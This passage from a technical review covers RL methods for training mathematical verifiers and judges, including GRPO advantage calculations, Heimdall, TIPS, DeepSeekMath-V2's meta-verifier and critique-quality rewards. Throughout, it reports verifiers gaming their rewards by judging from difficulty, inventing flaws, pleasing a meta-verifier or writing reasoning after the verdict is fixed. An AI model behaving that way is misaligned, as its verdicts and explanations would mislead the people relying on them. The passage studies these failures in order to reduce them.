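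The resulting verifier scored 67.5 on ProcessBench. Training on single checks gave 63.9, and training on checks by a model that could see the right answer gave 66.4. Seeing the answer biased that model toward accepting flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and rejecting sound steps in solutions that didn't.

They also labelled 788 steps by hand. The majority labels agreed with the hand labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for single checks. If every check had an independent 76% chance of being right, a majority vote of 16 would be right about 98% of the time. The checks must therefore share some mistakes, which voting can't remove.

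The verifier that scored 67.5 outputs only a label for each step and a final verdict. Training it to also explain each label lowered the score to 65.7, whereas written analysis had raised GenPRM's score by 15 points. The most likely reason for the difference is that *ScalePRM* started from a base model without reasoning training, although neither paper tests this. The explanations did help when the verifier provided the reward for training a generator by RL. The generator averaged 41.1% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.0% when the verifier gave only labels.

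## Reinforcement learning from the final verdict

The verifiers in the previous section learned from critiques that a teacher model had written. *Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025) did without a teacher by treating verification as a problem with a known answer. Each solution in the training data is either correct or incorrect, and comparing its final answer with the reference answer shows which. Developers can therefore train a verifier with the same reinforcement learning they use to train models to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it for each correct verdict.

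The reward depends only on the verifier's final verdict. The verifier may check the steps in order, solve the problem afresh or try the answer on a small case, and training reinforces whatever tends to lead to a right verdict. Unlike in SFT, the verifier trains on its own text, and it can learn checks that no teacher showed it. The drawback, as with filtering critiques by verdict, is that a lucky guess earns the same reward as a careful check.

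### How one group of verdicts becomes an update

Most of this work uses GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of an older algorithm, PPO. PPO trains a second model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO needs less memory because it replaces that prediction with the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt.

Suppose a verifier judges the same solution eight times and six of its verdicts are right. With a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward $\mu$ is 0.75 and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.433. GRPO gives output $i$, with reward $R_i$, the advantage

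$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Each right verdict gets 0.25/0.433, or about +0.58, and each wrong one gets −0.75/0.433, or about −1.73. Training raises the probability of every token in the six right outputs, including those in the critique, and lowers the probability of every token in the two wrong ones. Each wrong output counts three times as much as each right one because there are a third as many wrong outputs.

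If all eight verdicts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a more general result for right-or-wrong rewards. With $k$ right outputs out of $G$, the update is the difference between the average gradients of the right and wrong outputs, multiplied by

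$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

For a group of eight, this multiplier is 0.50 when four outputs are right, 0.43 when six are, 0.33 when seven are and zero when all are. If the model has probability $p$ of being right each time, a group of $G$ outputs is unanimous (all right or all wrong) with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight outputs, that is 43% for a verifier that is right 90% of the time and 66% for one that is right 95% of the time, so more of the computation is wasted as the verifier improves. For problem-solving, Bay and Yearick calculated from the solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous.

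Two popular variants change how the algorithm uses $\sigma$. DAPO discards unanimous groups and samples replacements. Dr. GRPO does not divide by $\sigma$, so the advantages in the example become +0.25 and −0.75, and lopsided groups have less influence than in GRPO.

If a wrong solution is so convincing that all eight outputs accept it, GRPO does nothing to correct the mistake. These mistakes are among the most harmful for a verifier because best-of-N is especially likely to select such solutions. If a verifier only guesses, fewer than 1% of its groups are unanimous, so its updates are large, but chance determines which outputs they reinforce.

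### Heimdall and the difficulty shortcut

Shi and Jin, who work at ByteDance, trained a reasoning model with PPO. Let $y$ be the solution's label and $y'$ the verdict, each 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The reward is

$$R(y, y') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y' = y \\ -1 & \text{if } y' \ne y \end{cases}$$

The problems came from mathematics competitions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote 16 solutions to each, and a program labelled them by their final answers. The researchers showed the verifier only the summary that followed the solver's long thinking.

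They also dropped every problem whose solutions were all right or all wrong. Suppose a very hard problem has 16 wrong solutions. A verifier that answers "incorrect" whenever a problem looks hard is rewarded all 16 times without finding any mistakes. Similarly, it can learn from problems with only right solutions to answer "correct" whenever a problem looks easy. Unanimous groups in GRPO are a separate issue, which concerns several verdicts on one solution. Accuracy was lower without the filter, and the gap widened during training.

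The filtered run raised the verifier's accuracy on AIME 2024 solutions from 62.5% to 94.5%. The verifier passed o1-mini's score of 80.9% in fewer than 20 training steps. Its accuracy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while its responses kept getting longer. The researchers attribute this to the model working on the hardest part of the training data. Taking the majority verdict from up to 64 checks of each solution raised accuracy to 97.5%.

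AIME 2024 was also used to select the best checkpoint, so these figures may be slightly too high. On AIME 2025, which was not used for selection, repeated voting scored 96.0%, while o1-mini scored 75.3% and accepting every solution would have scored about 54%.

In its written reasoning, the trained verifier followed derivations step by step and tested conclusions against the conditions of the problem. For a problem about a sequence of fractions, it confirmed the algebra behind a general formula, then computed an early term to test the formula. The errors that remained after voting were systematic and not closely tied to how hard a problem was to solve. On one problem that the solver got right 67% of the time, the verifier misjudged 17 of the 64 solutions.

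The verifier transferred fairly well to other solvers. All its training solutions came from the smaller DeepSeek model, but it correctly judged 90.1% of solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and 89.9% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model.

Shi and Jin also tested the verifier on ten olympiad proofs, a kind of problem absent from its training. Experts found two of the proofs sound and eight flawed, and the verifier judged nine of the ten correctly. Rejecting every proof would have scored eight, so the stronger evidence is that it accepted both sound proofs while rejecting seven of the flawed ones. The flawed proof it accepted relied on an unstated assumption.

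### Choosing an answer pessimistically

To choose among candidate solutions, Shi and Jin use the kind of rule that Montgomery and colleagues tested with a classifier. Suppose there are $N$ solutions and the verifier checks each one $M$ times. Let $N_a$ be the number of solutions that give answer $a$, and $\bar r(a)$ the share of checks that accept them. The system returns the answer with the highest value of

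$$\bar r(a) - \alpha\,\frac{\ln(NM)}{N_a M + 1}$$

The second term penalizes having little evidence. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.1. A very large $\alpha$ would turn the rule into majority voting, and setting it to zero would leave only the verifier's average.

Suppose 15 of 16 solutions give the answer 70 and the other gives 64. The verifier accepts 93.3% of the time when the answer is 70 and every time when it is 64.

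| Checks per solution | Answer | Share accepted | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0.933 | 0.017 | **0.916** |
| 1 | 64 | 1.000 | 0.139 | 0.861 |
| 16 | 70 | 0.933 | 0.002 | 0.931 |
| 16 | 64 | 1.000 | 0.033 | **0.967** |

With one check per solution, the rule returns 70 because the lone solution may have been accepted by luck. If all 16 checks accept that solution, the rule returns 64. Majority voting would return 70 in both cases.

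On AIME 2025, a single solution from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was right 54.2% of the time. Pessimistic selection raised this to 70.0% with 16 times the compute, and to 83.3% with 256 solutions and 64 checks of each. Majority voting also eventually reached 70%, but did not improve further with more samples. The 83.3% result is therefore better evidence for pessimistic selection than the 70.0% result, but it required over 16,000 checks per problem, and its lead over voting is only four problems on a 30-problem test.

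A perfect selector would have scored 93.3% on the same solutions. Four problems had only one right solution among the 256, and Heimdall selected it for one of them. The other three required spatial reasoning, a weakness of Heimdall's base model. The researchers found that, within a fixed budget, adding solutions helped more often than adding checks, since a verifier can't select a right answer that nobody has sampled.

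*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses the name "pessimistic verification" for a different rule, under which a proof passes only if all eight independent checks accept it. If each check has a 30% chance of detecting a subtle flaw, at least one of the eight will detect it 94% of the time. But if each check also rejects 3% of sound proofs, the rule rejects 22% of sound proofs. The rule doesn't group solutions by final answer, so it works for proofs, where Shi and Jin's grouping is hard to apply.

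### Step labels from a verdict reward

Heimdall judges whole solutions, but Fan and colleagues used the same kind of reward to train a process verifier, which judges each step. Their method, TIPS, needs no step labels. The reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the verifier wrote about the steps. They use GRPO without the division by $\sigma$ and apply the advantage to every token, so training makes the verifier's step labels more or less likely along with the verdict that follows them.

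One of their examples shows why this might work. The problem is to calculate zero raised to an enormous positive power. The solution cites the rule that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1, and gives 1 as the answer. Before any TIPS training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model identified that the solution had swapped the base and the exponent, marked that step as wrong, and therefore rejected the answer. If checking steps carefully leads to better verdicts in general, rewarding correct verdicts should also encourage careful checking.

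ProcessBench F1 rose from 63.8 to 77.7 for the ordinary version of this model and from 60.3 to 85.2 for the version trained to reason at length. The gain in selecting answers was much smaller. When choosing among eight solutions, the reasoning model averaged 73.3% over five benchmarks with this training, compared with 72.8% without it and 67.8% for majority voting.

The improvement doesn't seem to come from better mathematical ability. As a control, the researchers trained the ordinary version to solve problems, rewarding it for correct final answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 53.3% to 55.8%, but its ProcessBench F1 fell from 63.8 to 62.8. TIPS left its AIME accuracy unchanged.

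### What the information bound guarantees

Fan and colleagues support the method with a bound on how much the written reasoning must reveal about the steps. Let $R$ be the model's internal representation after it has read the problem and solution but before it writes anything. Let $Z$ be the reasoning it writes, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome and $P_e$ the share of wrong verdicts. $H$ denotes entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, $H_b(P_e)$ is the entropy of a two-way outcome with probability $P_e$, and $I$ denotes the information that one quantity carries about another. Then

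$$I(Z;Y\mid R) \;\ge\; H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information the reasoning adds about the steps after the first reading. The right side is the uncertainty about the outcome after that reading, minus one term for the verifier's errors and another for any uncertainty that would remain even if one knew which steps were right.

Suppose the first reading leaves the outcome as uncertain as a coin flip (one bit), and knowing the step labels would reduce this uncertainty to 0.1 bits. A verifier with a 20% error rate has $H_b = 0.72$, so its reasoning must carry at least 0.18 bits about the steps. At a 5% error rate, $H_b$ is 0.29 and the minimum rises to 0.61 bits.

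This bound does not guarantee that a verifier can locate errors. The outcome is binary, so the right side is at most one bit, while locating the first error in a ten-step solution can take more than three bits. Reasoning that revealed only the outcome would satisfy the bound, because knowing that a solution fails already gives some information about its steps. A verifier could therefore meet the bound by solving the problem from scratch and comparing answers, without finding the mistake. Experiments are needed to determine whether the step labels are accurate.

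In one such test, two annotators examined the ordinary model's output on 60 ProcessBench solutions. The model correctly located the first error in 47 cases and also explained it accurately in 38 of those.

### When the transfer should fail

The bound suggests several reasons why better verdicts might not lead to better step labels. One is that the model can predict the outcome without checking anything, for example because wrong solutions look messier, so its reasoning adds little to the prediction. None of the TIPS experiments directly varies how easily the model can do this. Heimdall's unfiltered run comes closest, because its verifier could use a problem's difficulty as a shortcut.

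The method should also fail if RL doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. Fan and colleagues observed this when they had the model give its labels without reasoning. The average output shrank from 1,829 tokens to 48, and samples hardly varied. This produced unanimous groups, which gave GRPO little training signal. Verdict accuracy fell by 5.6 points and F1 rose by 0.7, compared with gains of 17.6 and 13.9 points when the model reasoned first.

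A weak base model may be unable to put its checking into words. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In the reasoning version, verdict accuracy and F1 rose together and then held steady. In the original version, verdict accuracy improved quickly, but F1 peaked early and then fell, apparently because the model had learned to detect that a solution was wrong without locating the error. The reward alone would not have revealed this decline. The researchers suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and the responses start getting shorter, which requires no step labels.

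The last condition is a loose connection between steps and outcome, which the researchers tested on agent tasks. In mathematics, a wrong final answer nearly always means that some step is wrong, but an agent can take only reasonable actions and still fail because it missed a necessary one or gathered too little evidence. The researchers trained the verifier on 2,905 recorded runs from four sets of agent tasks and measured how often it found the first bad step.

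| Base model | HotpotQA | GAIA | BFCL | τ²-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 57.2 → 58.0 | 35.6 → 38.0 | 34.8 → 35.6 | 42.4 → 48.4 | 42.5 → 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 60.4 → 61.2 | 33.6 → 41.2 | 37.2 → 43.6 | 43.6 → 50.4 | 43.7 → 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 56.8 → 53.6 | 31.6 → 48.8 | 30.8 → 32.4 | 46.8 → 49.2 | 41.5 → 46.0 |

All three models improved on average, but by far less than in mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter model got worse on HotpotQA, whose questions each require several documents. The training runs came from the same four sources as the test, so the table gives little evidence of how the models would perform on unfamiliar agent tasks. Even the best model missed the first bad step about half the time.

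### Judging replies that have no checkable answer

Heimdall and TIPS both need solutions that a program can check. For their judge J1, Whitehouse and colleagues obtained labels for open-ended requests by controlling how the replies were generated. For 17,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, a model wrote an altered version of the user's instruction and answered that instead. The judge has to pick a reply to the original instruction over this one. Another 5,000 pairs come from MATH, where the worse reply has the wrong final answer. For both kinds of prompt, GRPO rewards a right choice with 1 and a wrong one with 0.

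The WildChat labels record which reply answered the user's actual request, which is only part of what makes a reply good. The results are partly consistent with this limitation. Training raised the 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 65.7% to 72.9% on the half of the PPE benchmark that tests correctness, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on the half that records human preferences. The 8-billion-parameter judge, however, improved by about four points on each half.

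A judge that compares two replies may also change its verdict when they swap places. To address this, Whitehouse and colleagues tried rewarding the judge only if it chose correctly in both orders. They also tried a judge that scores one reply at a time, from 0 to 10. Individual replies had no score labels, so they trained this judge on pairs. It scored each reply separately and received a reward of 1 if the better reply got the higher score.

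| Judge with 8 billion parameters | Right in the original order | Right in both orders | Verdict changes, or scores tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, compares two replies | 54.7% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Reward for each right verdict | 59.2% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Reward only if right in both orders | 58.4% | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| Scores each reply separately | – | 53.8% | 9.4% |

These results are for the correctness half of PPE. Accuracy is usually reported for a single order, which hides most of the problem. One judge scored 59% that way but was right in both orders only 39% of the time. The scoring judge is also more practical for test-time scaling, because ranking 16 candidates takes 16 scores, while comparing every pair would take 120 verdicts.

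Whitehouse and colleagues report that penalizing wrong verdicts made the judge slightly worse overall, but the penalty probably made no real difference. Under GRPO's usual formula, rewards of 1 and −1 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, because the formula subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Scores rose 2.9 points on one small benchmark and fell 6.3 on another with 205 pairs, which looks like ordinary variation between training runs.

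Some training with a "verifiable reward" is closer to SFT than to this kind of RL. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) have a larger model write several judgements of each example, keep those with the right verdict, and train on them with the SFT loss plus a policy-gradient loss. They apply the policy-gradient loss only to the verdict token, arguing that the reward depends only on that token. A full policy gradient, as in GRPO, would also adjust the reasoning before the verdict, because the verdict depends on it. Their loss instead gives the verdict extra weight in what is otherwise SFT. The 7-billion-parameter judge still averaged 72.1% on four judging benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for its base model.

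### Graded scores

A reward of 1 or 0 gives a verifier no reason to express doubt. If it believes that a solution has a 70% chance of being right, its best policy is to answer "correct" every time. Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, wanted scores that a system could use to decide whether to keep sampling. Their Explanatory Verifier reads two solutions to the same problem, reasons about them, and rates each from 0 to 10. A rating $v$ becomes a probability $\hat p = 0.1 + 0.08v$, and the reward for a solution with label $y$ is

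$$y\log\hat p + (1-y)\log(1-\hat p)$$

The total reward is the sum of the rewards for the two solutions. For a correct solution, a rating of 10 earns −0.11, a rating of 5 earns −0.69 and a rating of 0 earns −2.30, so confident mistakes are penalized most heavily. The expected reward is highest when $\hat p$ equals the true probability that the solution is correct. Because $\hat p$ only ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, a solution with a 70% chance of being right should get 7.5 rather than 7, and anything above 90% should get 10.

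The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 3,634 pairs of solutions to 628 mathematics questions. Before training, the model rated most solutions 10, and about half the solutions were right at every rating. After training, the ratings spread out and came much closer to the actual share of right solutions. When the researchers later added programming problems, many ratings collapsed to around 5, the safest rating when the model can't distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. To counter this, they allowed longer outputs and removed the hardest problems.

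At test time the system generates two solutions, and generates more only if the verifier rejects both as wrong. This is useful when the two share the same wrong answer, since majority voting would count their agreement as evidence for it. The system was more accurate than majority voting when the limit on solutions was low and about as accurate when the limit was high, and voting used up to three times as many tokens. With a larger generator, Qwen3-32B, the system reached 77% on AIME 2025 with 75% of the tokens that voting used.

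### A reward that penalises length

FlexiVe, the verifier in *Solve-Detect-Verify*, has to give the position of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. This makes guessing much less profitable than it is with a yes-or-no verdict, but it requires a training set in which someone has marked the first error. The reward is 1 for the right position and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty that depends on the length $L$ of the response:

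$$P = \begin{cases} \min(P_{\max},\; c_1\max(0, L - L_{\text{fast}})) & \text{if the solution is sound} \\ \min(P_{\max},\; c_2\max(0, L_{\min} - L)) + \min(P_{\max},\; c_3\max(0, L - L_{\max})) & \text{if it has an error} \end{cases}$$

The reward thus favors short responses when the solution is sound and responses of between $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ tokens when it is flawed. The constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ set how quickly the penalty grows, and $P_{\max}$ caps it. If $L_{\text{fast}}$ is 200 tokens and $c_1$ is 0.001, a correct 500-token response to a sound solution earns 0.7 instead of 1.

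The penalty also affects unanimous groups. Even when all the outputs give the right position, their lengths differ, so GRPO favours those with the smallest penalties. A verifier that has mastered its training examples will therefore keep getting quicker on sound solutions, and may start accepting solutions before it has checked them properly. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) combines two aims differently, in that its judge can earn a bonus for choosing suitable tools only when its final judgement is right.

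Training used 1,526 examples, and the model had to give its diagnosis without its usual thinking. At test time, FlexiVe runs $k$ of these fast checks. If enough of them agree, the system accepts their result. Otherwise, it runs one slow check for every eight fast ones. The average F1 on ProcessBench was 79.7 with 32 fast checks and 80.8 with 128. Running 64 slow checks on every solution gave 86.3, even though training had covered only the fast mode. The difference is partly because fast checks that all miss the same error never trigger a slow one.

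*Solve-Detect-Verify* also compares this training with SFT on 10,000 examples and finds that RL generalises better. The SFT examples came from different problems and had labels from a language model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. In the full system, if FlexiVe finds an error in a solution, the generator gets one chance to revise it. With eight fast checks, accuracy rose from 56.6% to 73.3% on AIME 2024 and from 43.3% to 50.0% on AIME 2025. On AIME 2024 the system used 4% fewer tokens than the generator alone, because it also stopped the generator once a solution seemed complete.

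## Rewarding the critique as well as the verdict

A verifier rewarded only for its verdict can reject a flawed proof by citing a flaw that isn't there, and still earn full reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measured how often right results come with poor reasoning. Models' right answers to MATH problems almost never came with invalid reasoning, but when models picked the better of two replies, the critiques behind their right choices often didn't match the human critique. This happened in 26% of right choices for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge.

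The problem is most serious for proofs. A proof problem usually states its conclusion, so sound and unsound attempts end with the same line, and the verifier has to judge the argument instead of comparing answers. *AdvancedMathBench* includes 888 proofs that experts annotated error by error. GPT-5.5 scored 73.3% at rejecting the flawed ones when graded only on its verdicts and 55.1% when graded on its reasons too. If a generator revises its proof to fix an invented flaw, it may rewrite a sound step and leave the real error in place.

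Verdict-only training on proofs can also fail completely. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, noticed that some critiques contained repeated phrases or abrupt, unexplained verdicts. When such critiques reached the right verdict, training reinforced them, and the model's output often degenerated within 5 to 10 training steps. The researchers had a language model read each critique and cancel the reward if it found either problem. With this filter and a change in how the loss weights long outputs, a 32-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 proofs. But the filter checks only fluency, so a well-written critique of a nonexistent flaw still earns the full reward.

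### Checking that the reported flaws exist

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, made the reward depend on the truth of the critique. Working at the Chinese company DeepSeek, they gathered 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap scores 0. The verifier reads the proof without a reference solution, lists the flaws it finds and predicts a score $s'$. If the expert score is $s$, the score reward is

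$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Experts then graded the verifier's critiques as well, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. It rates a critique 0 if none of the reported flaws is real and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are real, the critique gets 1, provided that its wording is accurate and its score fits the flaws. The verifier's complete reward is

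$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a proof omits one small case and the experts gave it 0.5. The verifier also predicts 0.5, but its only complaint is that a step divides by zero, when the denominator there is always positive. The score reward is 1. The meta-verifier rates the critique 0, so the product is 0. Other responses to the same proof would earn the following:

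| Verifier's response | Score reward | Critique rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts 0.5, reports the missing case | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicts 0.5, reports the missing case and an invented flaw | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predicts 0.5, reports only an invented flaw | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicts 1, reports no flaws | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row reflects the meta-verifier's instructions, which require it to accept any critique that reports no flaws, even if the proof has obvious ones. Only the score reward therefore penalises a missed flaw. A verifier that can't find the flaw in a slightly flawed proof earns more by reporting nothing than by inventing a flaw, but both responses earn zero if the proof is fatally flawed.

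With the new reward, the average rating of critiques on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same. The verifier apparently gave better reasons without getting better at telling good proofs from bad ones. However, the ratings came from the same meta-verifier that supplied the reward, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write critiques that the meta-verifier rates highly.

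### Labelling proofs automatically

As the generator improves, its errors become subtler and take experts longer to find. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling. The verifier writes $n$ analyses of each new proof. For every analysis that reports flaws, the system collects $m$ meta-verifications and treats the analysis as valid if a majority confirm it. If at least $k$ of the analyses that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, the proof gets 1. The system discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

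For example, suppose $n$ is 16, $k$ is 2, and eleven analyses give a proof 1, three give it 0.5 and two give it 0. A majority vote would label the proof correct. This procedure labels it 0 if the meta-verifications confirm both analyses that gave it 0. If they confirm only one, the proof is left for an expert or dropped. If they confirm none of the five analyses that gave it less than 1, the label is 1.

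The method relies on a reported flaw being easier to confirm than to find, and on at least one analysis finding it. If the verifier always misses a particular kind of flaw, the procedure labels a proof with only that flaw correct, and the next verifier learns from that label. Automatic labels replaced all human ones in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts in quality checks.

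### Searching for a proof

The verifier also supplies the reward for training the generator. The generator starts from the verifier's weights and learns to follow each proof with an analysis of it. The proof's score accounts for 76% of the reward and the quality of the self-analysis for 24%. A generator that writes a fatally flawed proof can still receive 0.24 by describing the flaws accurately, but receives nothing if it presents the proof as correct.

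For the hardest problems, the final generator writes 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. In each round, the system selects the 64 proofs with the highest average scores, pairs each with eight of its analyses (preferring those that report flaws), and has the model write one revision per pair, which adds 512 proofs. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds.

Human experts graded the competition results, but the system's own verifier graded some of the others.

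| Result | Graded by |
|---|---|
| Putnam 2024: 118 of 120 points (best human score: 90) | Experts |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025: five of six problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024: four of six solved, partial credit on a fifth | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench: ahead of Google's Deep Think on the basic half, close on the advanced half | Experts |
| 91 in-house problems: ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category | Its own verifier |
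| 2024 IMO shortlist: proofs improve over successive revisions | Its own verifier |

The Putnam score is strong evidence for the whole system. The comparison on the in-house problems is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek had trained its generator to satisfy this kind of verifier and the competing models had no such training.

### Comparing the critique with expert notes

In *AdvancedMathBench*, experts record the first fatal error in each proof, any smaller errors before it, and the reasons. A checking model then compares the verifier's critique with these notes, which is easier than judging the mathematics directly. The checking model agreed with expert assessments 96.7% of the time.

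One of the annotated proofs is meant to show that, among closed curves around a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Its fatal error is that it shows a shortest curve would have to be a circle but never proves that a shortest curve exists. An earlier step also contains a minor sign mistake. A critique earns 1 if it reports both problems and no false ones, 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses the sign mistake, 0.5 if it rejects the proof for the wrong reason, and 0 if it accepts the proof. A correct verdict based on an invented flaw therefore earns half the full reward here, but nothing under DeepSeek's product.

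The researchers used this reward to train a 35-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 2,000 expert annotations, then tested each addition on 94 held-out proofs. F1 combines the two preceding columns, as it does on ProcessBench.

| Verifier | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| RL on the verdict alone | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
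| RL on verdict and critique | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| With more annotated proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| With 1,200 repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Accepting only if eight passes agree | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Rewarding the critique added 2.6 points, a difference of only a few cases on 94 proofs. Most proofs hard enough to be worth annotating contained errors, so the verifier had come to reject proofs too often. To balance the data, the researchers had models fix flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, and including these repaired proofs added 12.7 points.

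The eight passes are far from independent. If they were independent and each accepted 81.4% of sound proofs, all eight would accept only 19% of sound proofs, instead of the 79.4% observed. The passes also tend to miss the same flaws, which limits the benefit of running eight of them. Eight independent passes would have caught nearly every flawed proof. The pipeline also gives the verifier a reference solution, which wouldn't be available for a new problem, so the 82.1 may overstate how well the verifier would select among candidate proofs.

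### Key points from human critiques

Expert notes are expensive, and *EnGRICH* tries to make a small number go further. It trains judges of paired replies on 60,000 pairs, of which only 12,000 have a human critique. One model learns from those critiques to list the key points that a good critique of any pair should cover. A second model checks the judge's critique against the list. If the critique gets $m$ points right, omits $u$ and misstates $e$, its quality is

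$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

With four points right, one missing and one misstated, $q$ is 8/11, or 0.73. A right verdict receives a reward of $1+\lambda q$, where $\lambda$ is a constant, and a wrong verdict receives 0 however good the critique. Unlike a verdict-only reward, this lets GRPO learn from a group in which every verdict is right, because the rewards still vary with the quality of the critiques. If every verdict in a group is wrong, the judge tries again after being shown the key points and its omissions, but not the correct choice.

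Averaged over seven benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter judge scored 69.2% when trained with *EnGRICH* and 65.9% when trained with GRPO that rewarded only the verdict. For a 12-billion-parameter judge, the scores were 70.3% and 67.4%. Removing the critique reward from the larger judge's training raised the share of correct verdicts with critiques that GPT-5.5 rated as unreliable from 17.1% to 25.8%. Other models also improved their answers more when revising with *EnGRICH*'s critiques than with critiques from the competing methods.

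The model that writes the key points had to keep learning alongside the judge. When the researchers froze it after its initial training, the larger judge averaged only 66.7%. That is slightly worse than with no critique reward, so a poor checking model can cancel the benefit of checking.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) also rewards the judge for both its verdict and how well its reasons agree with human ones. This agreement fell when training rewarded only the verdict, and the combined reward raised it from 25% to 37%.

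### Marking the error in an image

For images, a simple rule can sometimes replace the checking model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, trained verifiers to decide whether an image matches its prompt and, if not, to draw a box around the error. The reward for the box is its overlap with the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. For example, two boxes of equal size that share half their area score one third.

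On ViVerBench, a test of visual verification, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.654 before training and 0.671 after training with boxes that mark the error. It scored 0.670 when trained to explain the error in words, with another model comparing the explanation to a reference. Calculating the overlap between boxes took about a thousandth as long as that comparison. A verifier can't earn the overlap reward with persuasive wording, but it might mark the right object for the wrong reason, because the box gives only the location of the error.

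The researchers also questioned multiplying the two rewards. A verifier that reaches the right verdict 65% of the time gets no training signal for its explanations in the other 35% of attempts, however good they are. They therefore copied the examples with errors and used the copies to train the box alone. This raised the score from 0.671 to 0.680, and a 7-billion-parameter model gained a similar amount. *EnGRICH* ties the two rewards together because a model that could earn critique points with a wrong verdict might learn to exploit the checker. Separate rewards are safer here because a rule does the checking.

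### Whether the verdict depends on the critique

Even an accurate critique may have no influence on the verdict that follows it. A model could settle on a verdict as it reads the proof, then write reasons to fit. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this in models that solve puzzles. They cut the reasoning off after each of its $T$ tokens and compared the probability of the model's answer at that point, $p_k$, with its probability after the full reasoning, $p_T$:

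$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the answer is already 95% likely at the first token and the reasoning doesn't change that probability, the measure is zero.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks with a reward for the final answer. The measure fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. A second measure, of whether another model could recover the answer from the reasoning alone, fell on 17. On tasks where both measures ended low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. Fine-tuning on a few dozen worked explanations before RL raised both measures. Adding either measure to the reward also raised both, and left accuracy about the same.

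These models were solvers, so the results don't carry over directly to verifiers. In the TIPS experiments, verdict accuracy rose only when the verifier reasoned before judging, which suggests that its reasoning affected the verdict. However, a meta-verifier can confirm that a flaw is real without showing that the verifier rejected the proof because of it.

### Who checks the checking model?

A checking model may have the same weaknesses as the verifier it checks. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, describe an NVIDIA system that follows DeepSeek's search and most of its reward design. At the 2026 IMO, official graders gave it 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for gold. Its internal verifier and a separate jury of models had both estimated about 32. The difference came entirely from two problems on which the official graders awarded one point each. The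 researchers call this error a "shared blind spot". It was small, but comparing the two estimates would not have revealed it.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) found a larger gap on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, where a model gave DeepSeekMath-V2 an average grade of 73.8%, 11.9 points above the human rating. A different scoring rule lowered the grade to 57.7%, 4.2 points below the human rating.

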